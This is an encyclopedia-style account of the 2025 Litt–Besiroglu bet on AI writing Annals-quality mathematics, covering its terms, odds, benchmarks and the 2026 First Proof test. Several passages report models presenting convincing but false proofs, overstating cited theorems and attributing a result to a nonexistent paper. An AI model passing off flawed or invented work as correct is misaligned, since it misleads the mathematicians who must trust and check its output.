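# Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu's Bet on AI-Written Mathematics Papers of Top-Journal Quality by 2030

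## The bet of March 2025: terms, odds and judge

In March 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, bet Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, that by 2030 AI systems working without help would write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. Litt gave him 3:1 odds. The stakes totaled only $1,000, but the terms were unusually concrete for an argument about the future of AI, and people kept citing the bet as the models improved. Litt conceded in August 2026, more than three years early, though he said that AI systems had not yet written such papers.

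Litt works on number theory, which studies whole numbers and the equations they satisfy, and on algebraic geometry, which studies the shapes that polynomial equations define. He said in an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that he finished his PhD in 2015. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI in 2022. In April 2025, a month after the bet, Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Besiroglu was leaving to lead Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu had earlier bet against fast progress in AI. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) within a few years. Besiroglu conceded that bet in December 2023.

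### How the bet arose

On 9 March 2025 Litt started a thread on X mocking predictions of total automation. Litt wrote that AI would do everyone's job, smell flowers for them, and eventually "be the flower too." *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, an August 2026 interview by Be Giant, quotes the thread and describes the discussion that followed. Litt said models would probably do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Besiroglu expected it sooner and proposed a bet, and they worked out the terms on X.

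Litt said at the time that he thought it "quite likely" that AI would be involved in an *Annals*-quality paper by 2030, but "quite unlikely" that AI would produce one on its own. The bet was therefore about whether AI would produce such a paper autonomously, not whether it would be useful to mathematicians. Besiroglu would not win if a number theorist published in the *Annals* with a model supplying half the lemmas (the smaller results used to prove a main theorem).

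### What the *Annals* publishes

Princeton University's mathematics department publishes the *Annals* every two months with the Institute for Advanced Study, a nearby research centre. The journal dates from 1884. Annals of Mathematics' *Scope and details* promises "breakthrough results" of interest to a wide mathematical audience. Any journal would like to promise that, so the contents pages are better evidence of how high the bar is. Annals of Mathematics' *Volume 201, Issue 1, January 2025* (2025) lists six papers and one erratum, and its *Volume 202, Issue 1, July 2025* (2025) lists four papers. If those two issues are typical, the journal prints about thirty papers a year across all of pure mathematics.

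Three of those ten papers are recognisably number theory. Guido Kings and Johannes Sprang wrote 109 pages on special values of L-functions, which are infinite series that encode arithmetic information. L. Alexander Betts and Jakob Stix wrote 88 pages on Galois sections, objects that should correspond to the rational solutions of certain equations. Anthony Poëls wrote 24 pages on how closely algebraic numbers of limited degree can approximate a given real number. A paper doesn't have to be long to meet the standard. The January issue also has a 15-page paper by Richard Schwartz on how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. Each of these papers has a result that specialists wanted and did not have, with a complete proof that referees could check.

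### The terms

Besiroglu soon opened a question about the bet, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), on Manifold, a prediction site where people trade with play money. The question's description is the fullest statement of the terms. Besiroglu wrote there that the best AI models of March 2030 would be able to generate number theory papers at the level of those the *Annals* was publishing in 2025.

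That sentence sets a standard of quality, so the *Annals* does not have to accept a paper, or even receive one. The standard is fixed at its 2025 level. If AI made strong papers so common that the editors became more selective, Besiroglu would still only need models to reach the old level. The sentence concerns what models *can* do in March 2030, but it does not specify a test, and nobody committed to paying for one.

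The restriction to number theory favoured Litt somewhat. He later told Epoch AI that the models were "just not that good" in algebraic geometry and number theory, compared with a field such as optimisation. But the boundary of number theory is unclear. The listing in *Annals of Mathematics* vol. 201, no. 1 (2025) gives the Betts and Stix paper four subject codes, one in number theory and three in algebraic geometry. A judge could reasonably count such a paper or exclude it.

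The AI must also work autonomously, which Besiroglu defined as doing the task with no detailed guidance relevant to the mathematics. This clearly rules out help from a mathematician who suggests a strategy or points out a wrong step. It is less clear whether a person may choose a promising open problem for the AI, since that choice can be a real part of research. A clarification of 21 March 2025 added that the AI must do novel research, and that a text that could merely pass for research would not count.

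The AI may use up to $100,000 of inference compute per paper. This limit covers the computing used to run a trained model, but not the far larger sums a company spends on training it. Litt explained on Manifold that the figure was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. Without a cap like this, a company could meet the terms with a method too expensive for anyone to use in place of a mathematician. The cap is in nominal dollars, so inflation tightens it a little. At 2.5% a year, $100,000 in March 2030 would buy what about $88,000 bought in March 2025.

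Litt would decide whether all this had happened.

Litt later described the bet in different words on two occasions. The first was a February 2026 post, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, and the second was to Be Giant in August.

| | Besiroglu on Manifold, 2025 | Litt's post in Marginal Revolution, February 2026 | Litt in Be Giant, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
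| Field | Number theory | Not stated | Number theory |
| Standard | *Annals* papers of 2025 | "the best few papers published in 2025" | *Annals* papers of 2025 |
| Deadline | March 2030 | By 2030 | By 2030 |
| Human help | No detailed guidance | "autonomously" | "autonomously" |
| Cost | $100,000 of inference compute per paper | Comparable to human experts | Not stated |
| Judge | Litt | Litt | Litt |

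The February wording differs most from the others. Read literally, "the best few papers" of a year is a harder standard than a typical *Annals* paper, since the *Annals* alone prints several times that many. Dropping number theory makes the task easier, because an AI could then succeed in whichever field suits it best. Litt was most likely summarising from memory for readers who did not need the details, and the journal and the field were back in the August wording. The deadlines differ by a couple of months if "by 2030" means before the year begins, and by more if it means before the year ends. These differences would matter only if the result were close. In that case the Manifold text should count most, since one of the bettors wrote it within days of the agreement and the other answered questions underneath it.

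### What 3:1 odds mean

Besiroglu put up $250 and Litt $750. Write *p* for the probability that Besiroglu wins. Litt then gains $250 with probability 1 − *p* and loses $750 with probability *p*, so his expected gain in dollars is

250 × (1 − *p*) − 750 × *p* = 250 − 1,000 × *p*.

Litt's expected gain is +$150 if the probability of an AI success is 10%, zero if it is 25%, and −$350 if it is 60%. Besiroglu's expected gain is the opposite. The break-even point also follows from the odds. Downey (2026) explains in *Don’t Bet on the Super Bowl* that fractional odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance gives odds of 3 to 1. Litt's 3:1 odds against an AI success therefore correspond to a 75% chance of failure and a 25% chance of success.

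If both men expected to profit at 3:1, Litt thought the probability of an AI writing such a paper by 2030 was below 25%, and Besiroglu thought it was above. New Scientist's *Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history* (2026) described Litt as wagering that there was "only a 25 per cent chance", but someone who believed 25% would expect to gain nothing from this bet. The odds alone aren't enough to tell how far each estimate was from 25%, and Litt's phrase "quite unlikely" fits 5% and 20% equally well. With estimates of 5% and 80%, Litt would have expected to gain $200 and Besiroglu $550, while with estimates of 24% and 26%, each would have expected to gain $10. Two people who disagree can settle on any odds between their beliefs, depending on who is bargaining and how hard.

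Even those bounds are uncertain, because people bet for reasons other than money. In a comment under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch, one of the bettors in that wager, called small bets a way to get "cheap signaling". Litt, a professor, could afford to lose $750 to make a point in public, and Besiroglu, whose next company would promise to automate all work, had his own reasons to be on record as an optimist. The odds still deserve some weight, because Litt could have made the same point at less risk by offering even money, and he chose to offer three times as much.

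### Repeatable, with one exception

In the spring of 2025, a trader on Manifold asked whether one paper would be enough. Besiroglu first replied with ChatGPT's reading of the terms, and someone complained that the question's creator should answer it himself. Litt also replied, saying he understood the bet to be about a capability, "so repeatable". In his view, the models would have to be able to produce such papers regularly, not just once by luck, because the bet was a proxy for whether the best models have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians, meaning that they are better at research.

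He allowed an exception if an AI autonomously proved "the Riemann hypothesis or something" before 2030, in which case traders should expect the question to resolve in Besiroglu's favour. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, was then the most famous open problem in number theory. The exception fits a little awkwardly with the rule, since a single proof, however great, doesn't show that a system can do the same again. But it is hard to object to in practice, because Litt could hardly have collected $250 from Besiroglu on the ground that an AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis but had not repeated the feat.

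Repeatability also changes what the $100,000 cap means. Another trader asked whether it would be enough to start a few thousand attempts, each within the budget, and get more than one good paper, or whether the *expected* cost of a good paper had to stay within $100,000. Someone replied that it was the second, and advised checking with Besiroglu. On the first reading, if each attempt cost the full $100,000 and succeeded one time in a thousand, three thousand attempts would yield about three papers within the cap, even though they cost $300 million in total, or $100 million per paper. On the second, a system that succeeds one time in ten may spend at most $10,000 per attempt. Only the second reading fits the cap's purpose, which was to compare the AI's costs with those of a human-written paper.

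### A bettor who judges his own bet

Litt would receive $250 or pay $750 depending on his own ruling. This is a conflict of interest that people who run prediction markets usually avoid. The creator of Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems*, a PhD student in mathematics, promised not to bet because the outcome would depend on the creator's own judgment. Litt made the same promise in July 2025, when he opened Manifold's *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* That market would be settled by what he believed three years later.

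The arrangement with Besiroglu had a practical reason. Someone who knows the field has to read a paper to decide whether it is as good as those in the *Annals*, and Litt knows the field. The money was probably a smaller danger than one Litt himself described to Epoch AI. He said that the difficulty of a problem often becomes visible only afterwards, from the structure of the proof. With AI, this leads to moving goalposts, because once the model finds a proof, the reader decides that the problem wasn't so hard after all. Even an honest judge can make this mistake, and a judge who has publicly predicted failure is more likely to.

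On Manifold, Litt raised a case that the terms did not settle, in which models write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. He hoped the outcome would be more obvious than that, but promised that if it was not, he would "err on the side of giving the win to Tamay". This protected Besiroglu from predicting events correctly and still losing on a technicality, as happens to the bettors in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

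The promise could cost Litt money, because his own ruling would decide whether he had to pay. If he gave a 15% chance to a clear success by 2030 and another 10% to an unclear result, promising to rule for Besiroglu in unclear cases would bring the bet to break-even. Nobody could enforce the promise, and it covered only the cases that Litt himself would find unclear. It also did little to address the question of autonomy. A mathematician can judge a paper's quality by reading it, but not how much help the AI had, and one trader worried that a company might hide the human guidance behind a result. Litt would have to rely largely on what the AI companies told him about that help.

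## What each side expected, March 2025 to January 2026

When they made the bet, Litt and Besiroglu largely agreed about what AI could do in mathematics. Both thought models were good at short, self-contained problems and poor at producing new ideas. They disagreed about how long that weakness would last, which depended partly on whether mathematical research is harder or easier to automate than other work.

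### Litt's case: research takes months

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students, by solving five of the six problems. Litt called this "obviously immensely impressive" in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. But Litt wrote that competitors spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought the obstacles to AI doing such research were largely the ones that keep it from doing many other jobs, such as difficulty with long-term planning and consistency, and a lack of training data. He added that the labs might solve some of these soon, or might already have.

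Litt explained his view more fully in an interview with Epoch AI in January 2026. "No task that takes a human six months can the models do," he said. He added that he wouldn't be surprised if models also did good mathematics once they could handle software projects of that size. This made his forecast fairly fragile, because it depended on a limit that AI companies were trying hard to remove for commercial reasons that had little to do with number theory.

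Greg Burnham, one of the interviewers, pointed out that Litt had also said models lacked good ideas, and that more time wouldn't obviously supply them. Litt agreed, but said that a new technique is arguably a hundred known things put together, and that time is at least one ingredient. He rarely has a brilliant idea about a problem until he has spent months on it, though he didn't trust his introspection enough to say that time was all it took. If time is the main thing needed, a scaffold (software that makes a model plan, retry and check its work over many calls) and a large computing budget might be enough; otherwise, the models themselves would have to change.

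Litt was more definite about new mathematical objects. When mathematicians meet one, they "make friends with it" by working through examples and special cases until they develop intuitions. Litt's example was the theory of Gestalten, a new kind of space that the mathematician Peter Scholze is developing. Litt thought a model could find Scholze's paper online but couldn't learn by playing with the object. He thought a company would have to train a new model to get that understanding, which would cost far more than paying a human mathematician for it.

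Litt's experience with the models also supported his view. Whenever he thought about an open problem, he first asked the models for ideas, and these were "almost always nonsense". On a question in algebraic geometry, a model would typically look for the answer in the literature and go one or two steps beyond it. He had also counted 12 or 13 papers on the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, posted to mathematics' main preprint server in September and October 2025. All but one were nonsense, apparently written by language models. Some had reasonable introductions, and he had to read to the middle of the worst one to find the statements that made no sense.

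He said he would change his mind if AI produced an interesting new definition, a conjecture about some new phenomenon, or a technique with no precursor he could find in the literature. He had seen none of these from AI.

Litt's Manifold question set a similar standard. It would resolve yes if publicly available AI tools had an absolute advantage in all areas of mathematical research, including making definitions and conjectures, by July 2028. Traders put the chance at 34%. The wording was a little loose, because Litt also wrote that he would answer yes if the tools outperformed most professional mathematicians, "e.g. me", which is easier than beating the best specialist in every field.

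### FrontierMath and the meaning of a score

Both men had worked on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Litt contributed problems. Besiroglu is listed third among 24 authors on the 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark, according to the reference list of *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025). FrontierMath has hundreds of original research-level problems, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). More than 70 mathematicians worked on it with Epoch AI, which kept the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training.

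Each answer has to be a number or some other definite object so that a computer can mark it, which restricts what the problems can test. Chen (2024), in *FrontierMath*, explains that olympiad problem-setters want problems that require creative insight, and avoid those that can be solved with standard textbook techniques. A former Olympiad silver medallist who had helped select problems for such contests wrote in an early 2025 post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, that problems requiring insight are surprisingly hard to write when the solver submits only a number. A solver may also guess the number without a proof. Litt admitted that he had not fully taken in the requirement that his problems be guess-proof.

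Around the time of the bet, OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini solved 32% of the benchmark's problems, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, commented that no publicly accessible version of the model could reach the higher figure, and that OpenAI's run had used far more reasoning. *Thinking Machines* (2025) recounts that OpenAI had financed the benchmark and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them.

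The medallist then tried o3-mini on problems that require proofs. It did somewhat worse than the medallist had in ninth grade and, as far as the medallist knew, could not solve any recent Olympiad problem. A person who could solve a third of FrontierMath would not struggle with school competitions, so the score clearly did not indicate the same ability in a model as it would in a person.

Litt's explanation was that benchmarks mostly measure knowledge in models, even when the same questions measure reasoning in people. Someone working on a hard problem usually knows only a little of the relevant literature. They have to realise that a helpful intermediate result might exist, which takes a lot of reasoning, and then find or prove it. A model that has memorised the literature already knows the result and can skip this reasoning. Litt said that any human who matched the models on FrontierMath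 would probably be a very successful researcher, but the models were not.

Burnham had data on this from FrontierMath, whose problems are each rated for background knowledge, execution (roughly, how long and fiddly the solution is) and creativity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background and execution, but its scores did not correlate with the creativity ratings. Burnham said that GPT-5 and other models followed the same pattern. This fits Litt's account, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because creativity is hard to rate and ratings that were mostly noise would also show no correlation.

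The medallist's comparison was also soon out of date. Within about four months of the post, AI systems went from failing at Olympiad problems to winning gold. Meanwhile, the best FrontierMath score that Epoch AI listed in September 2025 was GPT-5's 24.83%. Litt and the medallist were right that a benchmark score was little evidence of how well AI could write proofs, but that was no reason to expect slow progress on proofs.

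### Besiroglu's case: mathematics comes early

In April 2025, a month after the bet, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, his co-founder at Mechanize. Much of what they said about mathematics resembled Litt's views. Erdil argued that reasoning models solve obscure questions because they can draw on the right theorem from, say, 1850, while a person with less knowledge would have to be creative. He said he had never seen a model produce a concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. Patel objected that reasoning models had existed for only six months. Besiroglu answered that six months was a long time, since a mathematician might do a good deal of work in that period while writing far less than the models had.

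Besiroglu thought the models were better than most undergraduates at self-contained problems, but "not very good" at finding new conceptual schemes or working out which directions would later lead to a big advance.

Besiroglu wasn't especially optimistic about AI in general, either. Erdil expected AI to do everything a remote worker can do by about 2045, and Besiroglu expected this roughly five years sooner. He counted one major new capability every three years or so over the previous decade, each of which had needed about a thousand times more computing than the last. He thought there might be room to scale up computing by another factor of 1,000 to 10,000 before it took a sizeable share of world output. He also thought AI might still lack capabilities such as coherence over long periods, which Litt considered essential for research.

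So Besiroglu bet that AI would write excellent mathematics papers about a decade before he expected it to take over all remote work. The most likely reason is Moravec's paradox, which he called "a very important framework" for their thinking. According to the paradox, AI tends to progress quickly on tasks people find hard, such as chess, and slowly on tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup. Besiroglu's explanation was that humans have evolved over a very long time to be extremely good at moving around and handling objects. Abstract reasoning is recent and evolution has had little time to improve it, so machines have less to catch up with.

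In the interview, Besiroglu used the paradox to argue that success at mathematics is weak evidence of a system's general competence. The paradox also implies that mathematics should be one of the first kinds of intellectual work that AI masters. Litt disagreed with that implication. He told Epoch AI that his job involved more lying on the couch and staring at the wall than most, but that its ingredients were pretty much the same. If Litt was right about this, and Besiroglu was right that full automation was fifteen years away, Litt should have won the bet comfortably.

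Besiroglu had lost his earlier bet against fast AI progress partly because he underestimated AI at mathematics. In 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu bet at even odds that AI would pass no more than one of seven milestones by the start of 2026. The two mathematical milestones were a score above 90% on MATH (a benchmark of competition problems) and an Olympiad gold medal. Others included a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher and a Tesla that made less than one major mistake in 100,000 miles. Barnett conceded in March 2023, nine months before Besiroglu did. In a comment under Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the bettors, apparently Barnett, wrote that his timelines had been too long and that he could have foreseen the loss by extrapolating past benchmark trends.

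When AI won Olympiad gold in July 2025, it had not yet met the dishwasher and Tesla milestones, much as Moravec's paradox would predict. That experience may have made Besiroglu more willing to bet on mathematics, although this is a guess.

### What the traders thought

Traders on Manifold mostly sided with Besiroglu. The price on Besiroglu's question was 63% in late October 2025. It fell to 56% by mid-December and was back at 63% in April 2026, when Litt also expected to lose. At 63%, Litt's side of the bet had an expected loss of $380. The exact prices don't mean much, because a question that closes in 2030 ties up a trader's play money for years, but they were all well above the 25% at which the bet broke even.

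The sceptics had two main arguments. One trader, who put the chance in single digits, wrote that current models made grievous mistakes as soon as a question was in some sense not standard. An *Annals* paper might need 25 pages of unfamiliar derivations without an error. This is difficult because errors accumulate. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each page right, independently of the others, a 25-page paper is entirely correct only 7% of the time. At 99% per page, the figure is 78%. A moderate improvement in reliability would therefore greatly improve the chance of a correct paper, and so would a way to find and repair mistakes. The trader mentioned one such way, a complete integration with Lean, software that verifies proofs written in its formal language.

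The other argument was that AI results might depend on hidden human help. The trader who raised it pointed out that people who could appear to make large advances in AI stood to gain hundreds of billions of dollars, and that more than six months after the Olympiad the public still didn't know exactly how the labs had won their golds. This is a good reason to distrust an announcement but a weaker reason to bet against the capability, since outside mathematicians would eventually be able to try a real system themselves.

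On the other side, a trader who admitted to not being a mathematician thought AI could produce such a paper with the help of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write and improve programs. AlphaEvolve might find a construction that people had thought impossible, and a model could then write a paper on the consequences. Litt was less impressed by AlphaEvolve's constructions, which he found interesting mainly because an automated system had found them, but he thought a later version might find ones of real interest.

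### From $4 million to a singularity

In the most ambitious comment under Besiroglu's question, a trader argued that if Besiroglu won, a singularity, or runaway technological progress, would basically be under way by 2030. The trader reasoned that *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each, AI could match its yearly output for $4 million. The trader guessed that a hundred times that output, for $400 million, would be worth more than all the mathematics humans do in a year. By that estimate, a company like OpenAI could spend $40 billion and get a century's worth of mathematics in a year. It could also spend a similar amount on AI research, build better models, and repeat the process.

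The arithmetic is fine, and it hardly matters that 40 papers is probably a bit high. The problem comes when the trader scales it up to $40 billion, which would buy a company 400,000 papers. It is hard to see how they could all be as good as those in the *Annals*. The $100,000 is the price of a paper on a problem that the model can solve, and a model would presumably solve the best of those first. Litt also thought that a model was like a single mathematician, with particular strengths and weaknesses. Running it 400,000 times would not produce the variety of a whole profession. There is also little market for so many theorems. Litt put US government spending on mathematics at about $200 million a year, so the company would be spending 200 times as much.

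A company might skip proving theorems and go straight to AI research, the step on which the argument depends. Besiroglu and Erdil were more sceptical about this step than the trader was. Erdil told Patel that better AI software had come largely from more computing power for experiments, and that automating the thinking would still leave research limited by computing power. Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when transport, finance, farming and much else had to change as well.

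Litt's view of mathematics supports the trader more than Besiroglu's does. If mathematical research needs the same abilities as any other demanding job, as Litt thinks, a system that regularly writes *Annals*-quality papers should also be able to do a lot of AI research. If AI masters mathematics early because of Moravec's paradox, as Besiroglu thinks, such a system might still be mediocre at everything else. Even on Litt's view, a shortage of chips could stall the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so a win for Besiroglu would be some evidence of faster progress but would not imply a singularity.

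### Where Litt stood in January 2026

Litt's forecast had changed little by the time of the Epoch AI interview. He first said that he had probably revised his estimate "more toward my side", which suggests he had become more confident of winning. But he then said that 25% felt "a little bit low", and later that he was still around 25% and would go a little higher. Burnham recalled that Litt and Besiroglu had moved towards each other's views, and Litt agreed. That fits his later remarks better, since he must have started below 25% to expect a profit. If "a little higher" meant 30%, he now expected to lose $50 on average.

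Litt said his forecast rested "primarily" on vibes. He joked about the old tradition in AI forecasting in which "five years" means soon and anything longer could mean never. He was more confident about the longer term, and thought it very likely that automated systems would have advantages over humans in many areas of mathematics within 15 or 20 years.

Litt expected much less progress on the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, six of which were still open. He predicted that AI would solve none of them autonomously within ten years, and that people and machines together would solve at most one. He gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 15% chance of being proved in that time. Mathematicians had some idea of what a proof should look like, because André Weil had proved an analogous statement about curves over finite fields, which are number systems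 with finitely many elements. But some of Weil's steps make no sense for the integers, and nobody knew how to replace them.

Litt also came to doubt the bet as a proxy for absolute advantage. He called it an imperfect one in the spring of 2025, mentioned "some minor problems" in July, and by January called it "a very poor proxy". He gave his own career as an example. He had published one *Annals* paper, while some mathematicians publish one a year and so produce them at a much lower cost. Yet those mathematicians could not simply replace him, because in some areas he sees things that they don't. A model that regularly wrote *Annals* papers might be like one of these colleagues, better than Litt by the terms of the bet but still unable to prove some of the theorems he can.

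One of the Manifold traders had made the same distinction in the spring of 2025, giving AI a more than 70% chance of being competitive with top mathematicians but a less than 35% chance of being dominant. A system that is better than every mathematician at everything can certainly write *Annals*-quality papers, but a system that writes them may still be worse than humans at much of mathematics, so the papers are an imperfect proxy for absolute advantage. If Litt was thinking of absolute advantage when he offered 3:1, he set his odds for a less likely event than the one he bet against.

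## February 2026: the First Proof test and Litt's changed forecast

After Litt's Epoch AI interview in January 2026, eleven mathematicians ran First Proof, a test of whether AI could prove results from their own unpublished research. The AI systems did better than Litt had expected, and on 20 February he wrote that he expected to lose the bet.

### Ten lemmas in eight days

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from fields such as algebraic topology, representation theory and numerical linear algebra. They had proved an answer to each one but had not published the proofs, so a model could not look them up. They posted the questions on 5 February, with the answers encrypted, and released the answers late on 13 February, which gave everyone else about eight days to try.

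Most of the questions were lemmas from longer papers, and many were too minor to publish separately. The organisers chose questions with proofs of about five pages or less because of the limits of public models at the time. Answers had to be full proofs, unlike in FrontierMath. Models could search the internet, but people could not give them mathematical ideas or help them find the core of a problem.

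The organisers wrote that they were testing only the last and "most well-specified" stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and developed the theory around it. An *Annals* paper usually depends on the earlier stages too. The organisers also did not choose the ten lemmas at random. They had tried about twenty questions on public models to find the limits of what the models could do, and left out any where the AI found an existing answer they had not known about. So a system that solved eight of the ten would not necessarily be able to prove 80% of the lemmas that mathematicians need.

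Nobody officially graded the answers in the first round, so the AI companies had to find their own experts to judge their proofs. The organisers wrote in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a report on the stricter second round, that they had not enforced any rules in the first.

### What the models solved

The organisers first tried two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, and got correct proofs only for problems 9 and 10. The AI's method for problem 10 was faster than that of Tamara Kolda, who set the problem. Kolda then traced the method's main idea to an earlier paper, which the AI had not cited.

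OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training. On 14 February its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of its ten proofs had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI had believed in its proof for problem 2, but withdrew it after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives the count as "at least five".

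Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a scaffold around Gemini that generates, checks and revises proofs. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports six correct solutions, based on the majority opinion of the experts the team consulted.

| Problem | Public models, tested by the organisers | OpenAI's internal model | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stochastic analysis | Wrong | Not among the five | No answer |
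| 2. Representation theory | Wrong | Withdrawn as wrong | Correct |
| 3. Algebraic combinatorics | Wrong | Not among the five | No answer |
| 4. Polynomials with real roots | Wrong | Likely correct | No answer |
| 5. Algebraic topology | Right statement, flawed proof | Likely correct | Correct |
| 6. Spectral graph theory | Unsolved | Likely correct, with a human hint | No answer |
| 7. Lattices in Lie groups | Wrong | Not among the five | Correct |
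| 8. Symplectic geometry | Repairable errors | Not among the five | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9. Tensor analysis | Correct | Likely correct | Correct |
| 10. Numerical linear algebra | Correct | Likely correct | Correct |

The two companies' systems together solved eight different problems. The total falls to six without problem 8, on which the experts disagreed, and problem 6, for which a person gave the model a hint. Litt counted six to eight across all attempts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a review from November 2026, still gives about five for OpenAI and six for Aletheia.

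Litt had weakly expected two or three solutions. He told Scientific American that this was his guess for "publicly available models", and he was right about those. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reported that amateurs and professionals working with public models had solved only one problem beyond the organisers' two. Litt had underestimated the companies' unreleased systems. Howlett suggested that these might have had better models, better scaffolds or undisclosed help from mathematicians.

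Problem 2 was the closest to the subject of the bet. It concerns Rankin–Selberg integrals, which number theorists use to study L-functions, and the task is to determine whether a single function works in every case. The public models often constructed a different function for each case, a much easier task that mathematicians already knew how to do. Aletheia solved the problem as stated.

### Human help and disputed proofs

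OpenAI's staff sometimes told the model to retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts on some problems. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* called this human input "strictly against the rules". OpenAI conceded that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. Its five solutions are therefore good evidence that the model could write such proofs, but weaker evidence that it could do so without human help.

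Feng and colleagues were stricter, pasting the ten questions into Aletheia unchanged and not intervening while it worked. They emailed the results to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline. But they ran two versions of the system, A and B, on different Gemini models, and used their own expertise to pick the better answer to each problem. Version A produced four correct proofs, and version B produced five if problem 8 counts. Choosing between their answers brought the total to six.

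They also had to decide what "correct" meant, and settled on publishable after minor revisions. That is why the experts split over problem 8, which asks whether a certain kind of surface made of flat pieces can always be smoothed. Three outside specialists approved version B's proof before the deadline. A mathematician inside Google had doubts, so Feng and colleagues asked more people, and five of seven called it correct. The other two thought it incomplete because it was vague about how to extend the smoothing from the surface's corners to its edges. None of the seven found an actual error. They disagreed about how much an author may leave to the reader, as journal referees also do.

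Version A's proof for problem 7 contained a definite error. It relied on the rule that if one space covers another twice over, its Euler characteristic is twice as large. The Euler characteristic is a number that describes the shape of a space. The rule can fail for infinite spaces, and version A had not shown that its space met the conditions. Aletheia's automatic check had marked the proof as fixable, but the revised version was still wrong. The mistake is also hard for other AI systems to find. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a test of a GPT-5.4-based checking system on this proof. To see whether the system could identify the real flaw, the researchers first cut a second argument that depended on it and added an assumption that experts take for granted.

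Version B solved problem 7 correctly, which may be the most impressive result of the test. The problem had appeared as an open question in a 2023 book by Shmuel Weinberger, one of the organisers, who later solved it with two colleagues. Aletheia needed at least ten times as much computing for it as for any problem it had solved before.

Most of the proofs people submitted were wrong. Litt told Howlett that the models produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with their eight or so solutions. The models cited published theorems as if they were stronger than they are, or made mistakes deep inside tedious calculations. In the organisers' own tests, one output attributed the answer to a paper that does not exist.

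### Why this changed Litt's forecast

Litt explained his new view in an essay, *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*. The title refers to a thought experiment in which superintelligent AI has filled a library with every possible proof. Litt thought mathematicians would be delighted with the library and would immediately start trying to understand the books.

Litt's argument about the bet was more practical. He said that the human help behind many of First Proof's successes, which sceptics could cite to dismiss them, is easy to automate. In some cases a person had spent eight hours coaxing the model, and in others had given it a one-sentence hint. Much of the coaxing consists of telling the model to look for gaps and try again, which a scaffold can do. A scaffold can also have a model write a hundred one-sentence hints and try them all, although this works only if one of the hints is good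 and the system can recognise a correct proof.

The results of First Proof's second round soon supported him. The organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and three university scaffolds, all using publicly available models. One scaffold, described in *ProofCouncil* (2026), solved six of ten new problems, according to the organisers' referees. A few months earlier, all the efforts with public models had together solved only three of the first ten. The scores are not strictly comparable because the problems were different, but public systems no longer seemed to need the coaxing.

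Litt also thought that models might get a long way by shallow generalisation, meaning the application of known methods to slightly new cases. First Proof had several examples. Problem 9 is a fourth-order version of a theorem that its author had published in 2024 for the third-order case. The AI proofs for problem 5 closely followed an earlier paper, as did the organisers' own proof. In January Litt had complained that models went only one or two steps beyond the literature, but he now took more seriously how much research consists of such steps.

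It is less clear that this is enough for the *Annals*. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the correct AI proofs he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", while mathematicians were trying to build the mathematics of the 21st century. Litt was more cautious about originality, telling *Scientific American* that "nothing in math is totally without precedent". If he is right, Besiroglu could win with a model that writes some *Annals* papers by combining known techniques well, without inventing a new theory.

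### The obstacles that remained

Litt still saw several obstacles, including that the models did not seek the truth. He told Howlett that students make errors too, but are "definitely not trying to make errors". A model that produces a convincing false proof when it cannot find a real one leaves the hardest part of the work to someone else. Aletheia's designers had tried to deal with this by letting it return no answer, which it did on four problems. Even so, each version submitted at least one answer that experts rejected.

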